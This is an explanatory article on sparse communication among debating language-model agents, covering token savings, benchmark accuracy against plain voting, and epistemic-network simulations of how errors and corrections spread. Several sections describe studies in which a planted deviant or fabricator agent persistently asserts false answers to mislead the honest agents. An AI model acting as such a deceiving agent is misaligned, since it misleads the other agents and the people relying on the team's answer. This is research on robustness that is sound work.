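# Sparse communication among language-model agents: how far it contains false claims and how far it blocks corrections

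## What is sparse communication among debating agents, and what is it meant to do?

In multi-agent debate, several running instances of a language model, called agents, answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then usually vote. In most versions, every agent reads the answers of all the others. With sparse communication, each agent reads answers from only some of them. This is meant to save money by shortening prompts, and to limit how many agents can be misled by one that keeps asserting something false. But it can also keep an honest agent that has made a mistake from reading the answer that would have corrected it.

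### One debate, step by step

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure and illustrated it with a school math problem. The problem asks for the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Two agents first worked alone. One set up the wrong equation and answered 225. The other found 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a correct total of 595. Each then read the other's working. The first agent accepted the 140 rubies but got the emeralds wrong again and changed its answer to 560. It reached 595 only after reading the correct solution a second time.

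The second agent was honest, and its message was a correction that gave the right answer with reasons. The message also needed two readings to take effect.

*Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024), which brought sparse debate to researchers' attention, describes the procedure in three steps. In round 1, the agents answer independently, with some randomness in how the model generates text so that their answers differ. From round 2 on, each agent receives the question again with its neighbours' answers from the previous round, and all agents write new answers simultaneously. If they still disagree at the end, a majority vote decides the final answer.

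Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, express the middle step in symbols. Agent i has a set of neighbours N(i), which includes the agent itself because it also uses its own last answer. The agent's answer at round t is a function of the question and the answers that the members of N(i) gave at round t − 1. Changing the network changes only the sets N(i) in this procedure.

Teams of debating agents settle on an answer in different ways. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, surveyed 141 papers and found 97 designs with an explicit rule for doing so. Majority voting was the most common rule, used in 46.4% of these designs. Another 20.6% had the agents continue until they all agreed, and 13.4% had a language-model judge weigh the arguments.

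### Who reads whom

The communication topology is the graph that says which agents read which others. Agents are its points, and a link between two agents means that each reads the other. An agent's degree is the number of its neighbours, not counting itself. The density D of the whole graph is the number of links E divided by the largest number that n agents could have:

D = 2E / (n(n − 1))

With six agents, a complete graph, where every agent reads every other, has 15 links, so D = 30/30 = 1. A ring, where each agent reads only the two beside it, has 6 links, so D = 12/30 = 2/5. The density of a ring falls as the team grows, because the degree stays at two while the number of possible neighbours rises. With twenty agents, it is 2/19, or about 0.11.

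Three other shapes recur in experiments. A chain is an open line. A star has one hub linked to every other agent, and a wheel is a star whose outer agents also form a ring.

| Six agents in a | Links | Degree | Density | Messages per round | Rounds of exchange before one agent's message can reach all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 15 | 5 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| Wheel | 10 | 5 at the hub, 3 elsewhere | 2/3 | 20 | 1 from the hub, 2 from elsewhere |
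| Ring | 6 | 2 | 2/5 | 12 | 3 |
| Star | 5 | 5 at the hub, 1 elsewhere | 1/3 | 10 | 1 from the hub, 2 from elsewhere |
| Chain | 5 | 1 at the ends, 2 elsewhere | 1/3 | 10 | 3 to 5, depending on position |

The star and the chain have the same density, yet a message from the hub of the star reaches every agent in one round, while a message from the end of the chain takes five. Density alone is therefore a poor guide to how fast a message spreads, because speed also depends on where agents are in the network.

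A network's name can also be misleading. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NetSafe*, planted an attacker in several six-agent networks, one of which they label a "Star Graph". They report each network's efficiency, which is the average, over all pairs of agents, of one divided by the distance between them. A six-agent star would have an efficiency of 0.667, but they report 0.833 for theirs, which is the value for a six-agent wheel.

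A sparse network can change during a debate. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a rule under which each of eight agents reads two others, chosen at random each round. Most debate designs are not sparse, though. Motger and colleagues classed 72.2% of the debate designs in their survey as complete graphs. That figure includes two-agent debates, where no other arrangement is possible.

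### Two reasons for removing links

The first reason to use sparse communication is to save money. On a complete graph, each of n agents reads n − 1 others, for a total of n(n − 1) messages a round. If each agent reads only k neighbours, the total is nk. Gou and Liu (2026) use this comparison in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* to argue that full communication becomes a bottleneck as teams grow. For six agents, switching from the complete graph to the ring reduces the messages per round from 30 to 12. For twenty agents with two neighbours each, the reduction is from 380 to 40.

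Each message contains reasoning as well as an answer. All of that text goes into the reader's prompt, and model providers charge for prompts by the token (a word or part of a word). In their written mathematics tasks, Li and colleagues asked for answers of at most 100 words. At that length, an agent on the complete graph of six reads up to 500 words from other agents each round, compared with up to 200 on the ring. Using the ring cuts the bill by a somewhat smaller proportion than it cuts the number of messages, because every agent still has to read the question and the instructions.

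The second reason for sparse communication is to contain errors. These can come from a deviant agent, which is one that keeps asserting a false answer or breaking a rule, whether because of a fault, an instruction or its own strategy. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) write in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* that communication lets agents pool evidence but also creates paths along which an error can spread. Removing some of those paths should reduce the spread. In *NetSafe*, Yu and colleagues give this as the reason their less connected networks performed better.

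These are separate aims, and a measure can serve one without the other. Gou and Liu also have agents compress their messages to an answer, one supporting reason and a possible objection, which saves tokens but leaves every reader as exposed to false claims as before. The saving in messages follows from arithmetic, but containment is less certain because it depends on what agents do with the claims they read and on whether claims can spread only through the links. In the experiments in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind *NetSafe*), agents exchanged messages along a graph but could also search a shared simulated web and publish articles on it. An agent with no link to the source of a false claim could still find that claim in its search results.

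### How far one message travels

Suppose six agents, A to F, are connected in a ring and given the problem about the gems. A is deviant and insists on 225, while the other five have worked out 595. After one round, B and F have read A's answer. If they adopt and repeat it, C and E can read it after two rounds, and D can read it after three if C or E passes it on. On a complete graph, all five read it directly from A in the first round.

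If the roles are reversed, A alone has worked out 595, and the other five share the mistake that leads to 225. The correction reaches B and F after one round, C and E after two, and D after three, again only if the agents in between adopt it and pass it on. On a complete graph, it reaches all five after one round. These counts are the same as for the false claim because they depend only on distances in the graph, not on whether the claim is true.

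Suppose also that the debate ends after two rounds of exchange, so D votes without having read what A wrote. If A was deviant, the ring shielded D from a falsehood. This effect is containment, the reduction in a deviant agent's influence that comes from removing links. But if A was right, the ring left D with the wrong answer. This is correction loss, the corresponding reduction in the influence of corrections. Wang and colleagues write that the topology shapes both the spread of errors and opportunities for correction, and Gou and Liu warn that a fixed sparse network can lose critical error-correcting messages.

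Li and colleagues tested a version of the second case with real models. They placed one stronger model, GPT-3.5, among five copies of the weaker Mistral 7B. The stronger agent could spread its answer to all five in one round when it was linked to each of them. When it was linked only to the agent at the centre, it needed two rounds, and the second relied on that weaker agent to relay the answer accurately.

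Delays of this size matter because debates are short. Wang and colleagues stopped some of their eight-agent debates after two rounds of exchange. In two rounds on a fixed ring of eight, a message can reach only four of the seven other agents.

Each count is the largest number of agents that a message could have reached by a given round. It doesn't predict how many of them will then assert the claim, which depends on the model, the question and whatever else they have read.

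### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

A study can report that a sparse network "resists" a deviant agent and mean any of three things.

Containing a false claim may mean that fewer agents adopt it. The adoption rate is the share of agents exposed to a claim who then assert it themselves, whereas the claim's reach is the share of all honest agents who end up asserting it. Removing links can reduce reach by exposing fewer agents, even if exposed agents are just as likely to adopt the claim. Niu and colleagues record the two separately. They also distinguish agents that have explicitly rejected a claim and still have the evidence against it from agents that have never encountered it.

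A good measure of reach also needs a baseline, since some agents would have accepted the claim anyway. In the false-belief study, Yu and colleagues first tested ten models alone, and they accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the false claims. After ten rounds in a group with one fabricator and five honest agents, the honest agents accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and the network.

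Another possible meaning is that the honest agents answered more questions correctly. In *NetSafe*, Yu and colleagues measure this as the average accuracy of the five agents that are not attackers. Accuracy overlaps with adoption, since an honest agent that gets a true-or-false question wrong must be giving the attacker's answer. But the two can differ on a mathematics problem, where an honest agent may have made its own mistake, like the agent that moved from 225 to 560.

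Finally, the claim may be that the team's answer was right more often. When the team votes, the same drop in the honest agents' accuracy can lower the team's accuracy by just as much or not at all. Suppose a team of one deviant agent and five honest ones answers 100 questions, all of which the honest agents would have got right without the deviant agent. If the deviant agent persuades one honest agent on every question, honest accuracy is 80%, but the team scores 100% because each vote is four to two for the right answer. If it instead persuades all five on 20 questions and none on the other 80, honest accuracy is still 80%, and the team also scores 80%.

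In their false-belief study, Yu and colleagues report both the share of honest agents who accept a claim and the share of claims that every honest agent accepts. The first figure would be 20% for both of these teams, but the second would be zero for one and 20% for the other.

### With no links at all

Communication is sparsest when D = 0, where agents don't communicate at all and simply answer once and vote. Choi and colleagues treat this as a debate with zero rounds. It is a useful reference point because both effects of removing links are greatest there.

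A deviant agent in such a team can affect the result only through its own vote. In a team of six, that vote matters only if the five honest agents are almost evenly split. If four of them are right, they win by at least four to two. If three are right and the other two happen to share the deviant agent's answer, the result is a tie.

Agents that do not communicate cannot correct each other either. Du and colleagues describe cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one by criticising each other's reasoning, which a vote without debate cannot do. How much a team loses by limiting communication depends on how often debate helps, and the evidence on this conflicts. Du and colleagues found that three agents scored 81.8% on arithmetic after debating and 69.0% by voting alone. Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a different model, Qwen2.5-7B,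 on seven benchmarks and found that voting alone averaged 76.9%, while the best form of debate averaged 73.8%.

In the ring of six agents where only A has worked out 595, cutting every link prevents A from showing the others its working, so A has one vote against five however clear that working is.

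## Does sparse debate reason as well as full debate when every agent is honest?

On standard benchmarks, honest teams in sparse networks have usually answered about as many questions correctly as fully connected teams, while reading much less text. This is weaker evidence for sparse networks than it seems, because a plain vote with no communication often does about as well as either. If debate adds little to the vote, removing links can do little harm to accuracy.

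### The first comparison

Li and colleagues ran debates among six copies of the same model, with each agent reading five, four, three or two of the others (densities D = 1, 4/5, 3/5 and 2/5). The last arrangement is the ring. GPT-3.5 answered problems from one algebra topic in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and from a sample of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. GPT-4o answered questions from MathVista, which combines mathematics with images. The baseline was a majority vote among independent answers from the same model.

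| Accuracy (%) | MATH | GSM8K | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without debate | 60.0 | 80.0 | 53.0 |
| D = 1 (complete graph) | 64.0 ± 1.4 | 84.5 ± 1.5 | 58.2 ± 1.5 |
| D = 4/5 | 67.5 ± 2.0 | 83.5 ± 0.5 | 57.8 ± 1.9 |
| D = 3/5 | 63.0 ± 1.8 | 86.5 ± 1.5 | 55.4 ± 0.9 |
| D = 2/5 (ring) | 66.0 ± 2.3 | 84.5 ± 0.8 | 59.4 ± 0.6 |
| Input tokens saved by the ring | 41.5% | 43.6% | 33.1% |

The saving is smaller on MathVista because every prompt also contains the image. Without the image tokens, it is 40.6%.

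Accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with density. The best density was different on each benchmark, and D = 3/5 was the best on GSM8K but the worst on the other two. Li and colleagues also had agents judge which of two chatbot dialogues was more helpful or less harmful, using GPT-3.5 and the smaller Mistral 7B, which adds four comparisons. The ring matched or beat the complete graph in all seven comparisons, by two points at most. But D = 3/5, which also has fewer links than the complete graph, did worse than it in five of the seven, which would be surprising if hearing fewer others reliably improved reasoning.

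The samples were also small, at 100 questions per GPT experiment. At an accuracy of 64%, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 4.8 points. The comparison between densities is more precise because Li and colleagues reused one set of first-round answers for every network, but the ± ranges therefore omit the variation that new first-round answers or different questions would add. Even without that variation, the ranges for the ring and the complete graph overlap on all three mathematics benchmarks.

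Two smaller tests on GSM8K gave similar results. Four agents scored 82.7% on the ring and 81.7% on the complete graph. Six agents scored 84.0% when each read any given peer's answer with probability 2/5 instead of having fixed neighbours, compared with 84.5% on the complete graph.

### Two proposed explanations

Li and colleagues had expected reading more perspectives to help, and they offered two reasons why reading fewer did no harm. The first concerns wrong solutions. They defined Q(n, p) as the probability that a single agent answers correctly after reading n solutions, of which a share p are correct. To estimate it, they built prompts with different mixtures of right and wrong solutions to three GSM8K questions and ran the model 100 times. They varied n from two to five to match the number of peers an agent reads at each of the four densities.

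Reading more of the solutions made a correct answer more likely on easier questions, where most of the solutions were right, and much less likely on harder questions, where most were wrong.

A simplified case shows how these effects could cancel out. Suppose a question has two possible answers and an agent adopts whichever one most of its neighbours give. If each neighbour is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, an agent with three neighbours is right 64.8% of the time and one with five is right 68.3% of the time. If each neighbour is right with probability 0.4, the figures are 35.2% and 31.7%. The two extra links therefore add 3.5 percentage points on the easier question and subtract 3.5 on the harder one. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both, average accuracy would be the same with three neighbours as with five.

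This would fit the lack of a trend, but three questions are too few to establish it. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a controlled study of logical reasoning, offers some independent support. Agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time, whichever model they ran on. Agents that faced an incorrect majority did worse, by an amount that depended on the model.

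The second explanation is that sparse teams debate for longer before they agree. Agents rarely change their answers once they all agree, so Li and colleagues counted only the rounds before that point as effective debate, and sparse teams had more of them. *CortexDebate* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in teams of five different models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, tested on eight benchmarks. After five rounds, all the agents agreed on 86.5% of questions when everyone read everyone, and on 77.8% when each read only its neighbours. The average scores were 59.8 for full debate and 62.2 for sparse debate.

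Slower agreement is useful only if the extra rounds improve the answers, and the evidence on this is mixed. In Sun and colleagues' neighbour-only debates, the average score rose from 56.2 after the first round to 62.2 after the fifth. In Choi and colleagues' debates among five copies of one model on a ring, average accuracy fell between the second round of exchange and the fifth, from 73.3% to 71.6% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 69.9% to 67.5% with Llama-3.1-8B. One possible reason for the difference is that different models make different mistakes, so a mixed team has more to gain from a long discussion than a team of copies.

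### Which links to keep, and when to stop

If two neighbours are enough, it might still matter which two. Wang and colleagues tested this with eight copies of GPT-4o-mini, each reading two peers per round, on five benchmarks covering science, mathematics and general knowledge. Full debates lasted 14 rounds. The team compared four main ways of choosing peers:

- **Ring:** each agent kept the same two neighbours throughout.
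- **Small-world:** each agent kept one neighbour and drew a new, more distant peer every round.
- **Random:** each agent drew two new peers every round.
- **Learned:** practice questions determined which links to keep, using a method adapted from an earlier system called AgentPrune.

Average accuracy across the five benchmarks was 76.3% for the ring, 77.1% for small-world links, 76.9% for random links and 76.3% for learned links. Three other rules, which switched between patterns during the debate, scored between 75.7% and 76.5%. All seven methods were within 1.4 points of one another. The standard deviation between repeated runs on single benchmarks was as high as 5.3 points, so the ranking is weak evidence that any method is better than another.

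Stopping early reduced token use much more. When Wang and colleagues ended the random-link debates at round 3, after two exchanges, accuracy was 77.3% and the average number of tokens per question fell by 78%, from about 57,400 to 12,400. Li and colleagues saved just over half that proportion on written problems by replacing the complete graph with a ring, although they counted only input tokens.

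Wang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with three other models on three of the benchmarks. With the newest, GPT-5.6 Luna, accuracy in full-length debates differed by at most 0.7 points between the ring and random links on every benchmark. Stopping at round 3 improved on the full random-link debate by 3.3 points on ARC-Challenge science questions, 0.7 on GSM8K and 4.0 on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. With GPT-4.1, however, stopping early lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 96.0% to 91.3%.

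The experiment is good evidence that which two peers an agent has matters little among honest copies of one model. It doesn't show whether two peers are as good as seven, because it had no complete graph. It also had no deviant agent and no separate test of voting without debate.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) come closer to answering that in *The Cost of Consensus*. They used ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B and had each one read two, four or all nine of the others. In the control team, the agents had no links, and each reconsidered its own previous answer before the final vote. None of the three densities beat this control on either of two difficult benchmarks.

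When each agent read all nine peers, the team scored 58.8% on a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, compared with 61.0% for the control. It used 18,240 tokens per problem, while the control used 5,396. On hard questions in subjects such as physics and formal logic, it scored 60.7% and the control scored 66.7%. Agents conformed almost as much when they read fewer peers. On the mathematics problems, they adopted the previous round's most common answer 69.4% of the time with two peers and 73.4% with nine.

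Bertalanič and Fortuna limit their conclusion to teams of identical small models without assigned roles. In these teams, agents benefited from reconsidering the question, but reading one another's answers gave no further benefit.

### Full debate, sparse debate and a plain vote

Choi and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing a complete graph, a ring and a plain vote on the same questions. The table gives average accuracy across their seven benchmarks, which cover arithmetic, mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and judgements about chatbot replies.

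| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Five agents, vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Complete graph, 2 rounds of exchange | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Ring, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Complete graph, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Ring, 5 rounds | 71.6 | 67.5 |

The ring and the complete graph are never more than 1.1 points apart for the same model and number of rounds. Both score below the plain vote every time.

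For Qwen, however, all of the vote's lead over the complete graph after two rounds, and more than half of its lead over the ring, comes from one benchmark of 100 arithmetic problems. Voting scored 99% on it, while two rounds of debate scored 76% on the complete graph and 84% on the ring. Across the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2%, the complete graph 73.4% and the ring 71.5%. For Llama, the vote leads both by more than two points even without the arithmetic benchmark.

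The averages also do not show one large loss from sparse communication. In a further test on GSM8K with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the ring scored 84.3% after two rounds, while the complete graph scored 94.0%. After three rounds, both scored 93.7%. The plain vote scored 94.3%.

Li and colleagues found that debate beat voting by four points or more on all three mathematics benchmarks, but Choi and colleagues suggest that some of this gain, and of the gains in other earlier studies, may come from errors in extracting the agents' answers. When Choi and colleagues told each agent to put its final answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0% on GSM8K and debate scored 88.7%. When they instead extracted answers with the method from the original debate paper by Du and colleagues, the vote scored 67.0% and debate scored 75.3%. The older method marked many correct answers as wrong, more often for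 agents that had not debated.

### Why exchanging answers might not help on average

Choi and colleagues also argue mathematically that debate need not improve on the vote. They model an agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent draws a ball at random to choose its next answer. After each round, it adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it has read, including its own.

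Suppose that an agent's urn holds S balls and that a share p of them stand for the right answer. The agent then reads m answers. If the agents that gave them also have an average belief of p in the right answer, then the expected number of right answers among the m is mp. The expected new share is

(pS + mp) / (S + m) = p

The agent's belief may rise or fall in any one debate, but the changes average out to zero across many debates, a property that makes the process a martingale. Voting, by contrast, improves accuracy by pooling independent answers, as long as the right answer is the most likely one.

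The condition holds when identical agents form a complete graph, because they all read the same answers and so keep the same beliefs. It need not hold on a ring. In Choi and colleagues' example, four agents on a ring each start with one ball for the right answer and one for all the wrong answers, and only agent 1 happens to answer correctly. Agents 1, 2 and 4 read that answer, and their belief in it becomes 2/5. Agent 3 does not read it, and its belief becomes 1/5. Because agent 3's neighbours now have higher beliefs, its own belief is expected to rise in the next round.

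But agents 2 and 4 together can expect to lose as much as agent 3 gains. After that round, the expected beliefs of agents 1 to 4 are 2/5, 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, which still average 7/20. The average also stays the same in any network where all agents have the same number of neighbours and urns of the same size. In this model, removing the same number of links from every agent changes which agents are likely to be right, but not the average expected belief.

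The argument's weak point is its assumption that every message counts as one ball, however good its reasoning. Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat between debate rounds, which fits the model. But it was flat only from round 1 onward. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on arithmetic fell from 81.4% for agents working alone to 54.0% in round 1 of full debate. A process that is neutral on average does not explain so large a fall.

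Different assumptions also lead to different theorems. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi and colleagues' result with one by Hu and colleagues, who treat debate as inference about underlying concepts and prove that it can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the urn model but let agents attach a confidence score to each answer. If right answers tend to get higher scores and agents give more weight to higher-scored answers, belief in the right answer rises on average.

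So the disagreement is largely about whether agents respond to anything in a message besides the answer it supports. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Debate Helps*. They took right and wrong explanations of equal length, removed every stated answer, and showed them to agents whose other information stayed the same. With both models and on both benchmarks, agents favoured the right answer more after seeing right explanations than after seeing wrong ones, so they were not just counting how many messages supported each answer.

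Zhao and colleagues also found that ordinary debate among four agents could beat a vote among 20 independent answers. Averaged over eight sets of questions, debate scored 74.8% and voting 71.6% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 60.1% and 58.2% with OLMo-3-7B. A single set of 60 questions about morality accounted for 2.5 points of the 3.2-point gain with Qwen3-4B. With Qwen2.5-3B, an older and smaller model, debate brought little gain over voting.

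### Small gains leave little to lose

Zhao and colleagues break down the gain from debate into three parts, which also helps to show what removing links can do. Let V be the share of questions that the initial vote gets right. Let H be the share where the vote is wrong but at least one agent has the right answer, and N the share where no agent has it. Then

gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

where R is the fraction of the H questions that debate recovers, I is the fraction of the N questions that it gets right anyway, and L is the fraction of the V questions that it spoils.

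Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the vote gets 75 right, a minority of agents has the right answer on 15, and no agent has it on the other 10. If full debate recovers 40% of the 15, solves 10% of the 10 and spoils 4% of the 75, it gains 6 + 1 − 3 = 4 questions. If a sparse network halves all three rates, because agents read fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones, the gain falls to 2 questions. That is half the benefit of full debate, but accuracy is only two points lower, a difference that a test on 100 questions could easily miss.

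The same reasoning applies to Li and colleagues' results. On the complete graph, debate beat their vote by 4.0 points on MATH, 4.5 on GSM8K and 5.2 on MathVista. A sparse network that did only as well as the vote would therefore have lost about five points at most. In Choi and colleagues' averages, debate did worse than the vote, so there was no benefit to lose by removing links.

Corrections may still matter even though removing links did little harm on these benchmarks. Every agent received the whole question, and most teams were copies of one model, so an agent seldom knew anything its peers could not work out themselves. A missing link could do more harm if one agent were much stronger than the rest, a case that Li and colleagues tested separately.

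### Mixed teams and long messages

Sparse debate did best in Sun and colleagues' experiments, where the five agents were different models. They tested their own method, CortexDebate, alongside the complete graph and fixed neighbours. In each round of CortexDebate, every agent scores its peers on the size and training of their models, their stated confidence, how far their answers differ from its own and how much they have taken part in the debate, then reads only those with at least an average score.

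The larger of their two sets of experiments used 1,000 questions from each benchmark:

| Score (%) | MATH | MMLU-Pro | LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without debate | 47.4 | 46.3 | 43.4 |
| Complete graph | 49.2 | 48.4 | 46.3 |
| Fixed neighbours | 49.5 | 49.1 | 54.1 |
| CortexDebate | 56.3 | 58.9 | 59.6 |

On competition mathematics and on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, scores with fixed neighbours and with the complete graph differed by less than a point, much as in the studies of identical agents. Fixed neighbours had a large advantage only on LongBench, which tests the understanding of long documents. The average input on that test was about 585,000 tokens per agent with the complete graph and 395,000 with fixed neighbours. Sun and colleagues argue that agents lose track of useful information in very long prompts, which would make extra messages harmful even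 when they are honest and correct.

CortexDebate's larger lead comes partly from its choice of peers. In a test that separated scoring from link removal, the scoring method alone raised the average score from 60.5 to 63.8 on a complete graph. Also using the method's scores to remove links raised the average to 69.4.

Sun and colleagues report that CortexDebate shortened the input by as much as 70.8% compared with a kind of debate that has longer inputs, in which agents also write reviews of one another's answers. Compared with ordinary full debate on the same benchmark, CortexDebate shortened the input by 57%, and fixed neighbours alone shortened it by 43%.

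## Why might a group reason better when its members hear fewer others?

Models of scientific communities suggest that removing links between members could make a group more accurate as well as cheaper to run. When everyone sees every result, a chance run of misleading results can turn the whole group away from the right answer before anyone has tested it properly. If results spread more slowly, someone may keep testing that answer long enough to find out that it is right. In simulations, this advantage appears on difficult problems but disappears on easier ones, and experiments with people have had mixed results.

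### Two treatments and an unlucky start

The philosopher Kevin Zollman made the best-known version of the argument, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, introduces the argument with an example of four medical researchers, A, B, C and D. They know the success rate of an old treatment, and a new one may be better or worse. Their initial probabilities that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, respectively. Each researcher uses whichever treatment seems better, so only C and D test the new one.

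The new treatment really is better, but both experiments come out slightly against it. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so the chance of getting two is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. D's odds start at 0.66/0.34 = 1.94 and fall to 1.94 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46. A, B and C end at probabilities of 0.18, 0.30 and 0.32. All four now prefer the old treatment, and using it gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never find out that they were wrong.

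If D had not seen C's result, D's probability would have fallen only to about 0.56, and D would have tested the new treatment again. Suppose the four researchers form a ring in the order A, C, B, D, so C and D do not read each other. After the same bad start, only D is still testing. Three favourable results in a row from D would raise B's probability from 0.30 to 0.59, and B would start testing too. One favourable result from B would then raise C's probability from 0.41 to 0.51, and C would resume testing. The ring therefore gives the better treatment a second chance, but D's next result is also bad with probability 0.4, in which case D gives up like the others.

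### Slower agreement, fewer mistakes

In the full model, the old treatment works half the time. The new one works with probability 0.5 + ε, but the agents know only that its success rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. They begin with random beliefs. In every round, each agent tries its preferred treatment n times and then updates its belief on its own results and its neighbours'. When someone tries the new treatment n times and has s successes, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that it is better by

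((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(2s − n)

The odds therefore rise when successes outnumber failures and fall when failures outnumber successes. A run of the simulation ends when every agent has gone back to the old treatment, or when every agent is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

Zollman ran the simulation 10,000 times for each network. Groups connected in a ring found the better treatment more often than groups in a wheel, which found it more often than groups in a complete graph. In a rerun of the model with ten agents, a success rate of 0.501 for the new treatment and 1,000 attempts per round, groups found the better treatment about 97% of the time in the ring and 89% in the complete graph.

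Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six agents. Among those with six, density predicted success better than any other common measure of a network's shape, and lower density was better. A hub made no difference in itself, so the wheel seems to do worse than the ring because it has more links. All the six-agent networks succeeded between 80% and 90% of the time, but their average time to success ranged from about 200 rounds to as many as 1,400, so a small gain in accuracy could require many more rounds.

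To see why, Zollman compared the complete graph of six agents with the most reliable network of that size. After disappointing results, about four times as many agents changed treatment on the complete graph as on the other network. When only one agent was still testing the new treatment, the chance that nobody would test it in the next round was almost three times as high on the complete graph. Agents on the complete graph had all seen the same results, which left them with less extreme beliefs, so one more bad result was more likely to change their minds.

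The same limit on communication that protects a group also delays it. As Zollman puts it, "When bad information is contained so too is good information." Groups that need accuracy above all should therefore have fewer links, while those that need a quick answer, or whose first guesses are probably close to the truth, should have more.

In a second version of the model, from 2010, each agent has a range of beliefs about an option's success rate instead of choosing between two possible rates, and the simulation stops after 10,000 rounds (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*). The ring again does better than the complete graph. But agents who start with strong opinions are slow to abandon an option, which protects a group in much the same way as removing links. When agents hold very strong opinions and also read only two neighbours, they may still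 disagree when the simulation ends, and the complete graph then does best.

In this model, disagreement helps if it lasts long enough for the group to test both options and then ends. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to human teams and argues that sparse networks, errors in transmission and people's reluctance to change course can all improve a team's solutions in this way.

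### The effect needs a hard problem

Zollman reported that the ring, the wheel and the complete graph ranked in the same order of reliability whatever the difference between the two treatments. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model across a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each, and found that the ring's advantage, which they call the Zollman effect, often disappeared.

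In the original simulations, the new treatment was better by only one success in a thousand. The next table shows how quickly the problem gets easier as that difference grows. Its two middle columns follow from the model's assumptions, and an "average result" is one that matches the true success rate.

| Success rate of the new treatment | Chance of fewer than 500 successes in 1,000 attempts | Effect of an average result on the odds that it is better | Ring's lead over the complete graph, ten agents |
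|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | × 1.008 | about 8 points |
| 0.51 | 25% | × 2.2 | under 2 points |
| 0.525 | 5% | × 150 | none |

At 0.501, almost half of all results point the wrong way and an average result is nearly worthless as evidence, so a group can easily have a long run of misleading results. At 0.525, one average result is enough to convince almost anyone, and misleading results are too rare to turn a whole group of ten against the better treatment. The ring's protection is therefore unnecessary at 0.525, and the ring is still slower.

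Larger groups also gain less from sparse communication, because the combined results of many agents testing at once are rarely misleading. With 100 agents and a success rate of 0.501, groups connected in a complete graph found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and groups connected in a ring found it in 100%, but the complete graph took 20 rounds on average and the ring 1,977. Sparse communication helps more when agents test in smaller batches, since they then update on short and often misleading runs of results.

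Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete graph beat the ring in Zollman's model. They did in a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which eight agents sometimes try the option they think is worse. Agents in the ring earned more on average when they did this 5% of the time, but agents in the complete graph earned more when they did it 35% of the time. Agents that explore on their own keep testing both options without needing a sparse network, so they can benefit fully from one another's results. Both differences shrank when the better option became easier to recognise.

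This also weakens the case for removing links where the effect is real. The ring helps most when good evidence is scarce, but it also gives each agent less of that evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest asking for more evidence before settling a question, or having some agents keep testing the less popular option. Either would guard against an unlucky start while still letting every agent read all the results.

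### Experiments on searching for better solutions

In another group of studies, agents or people choose among many possible solutions instead of two. Each solution has a score, and small changes to a fairly good solution may only lower its score, even though a much better one exists. A group can therefore settle too early on a mediocre solution.

Lazer and Friedman simulated this problem in 2007 with agents that copied the best solution they could see. In the long run, agents did better when they saw only those close to them than when everybody saw everybody. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, found the opposite in 256 online experiments with groups of 16 people, using eight different networks. Groups did better when the network spread solutions quickly, even though the problem had features that researchers expected to favour slower networks.

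The two studies varied slightly different things. Mason and Watts's experiment varied how many steps a solution needed to cross the group, but everyone had three neighbours, so the density was always 3/15, or 0.2. The experiment is evidence against slow networks, but it does not show that people would have done better with more neighbours.

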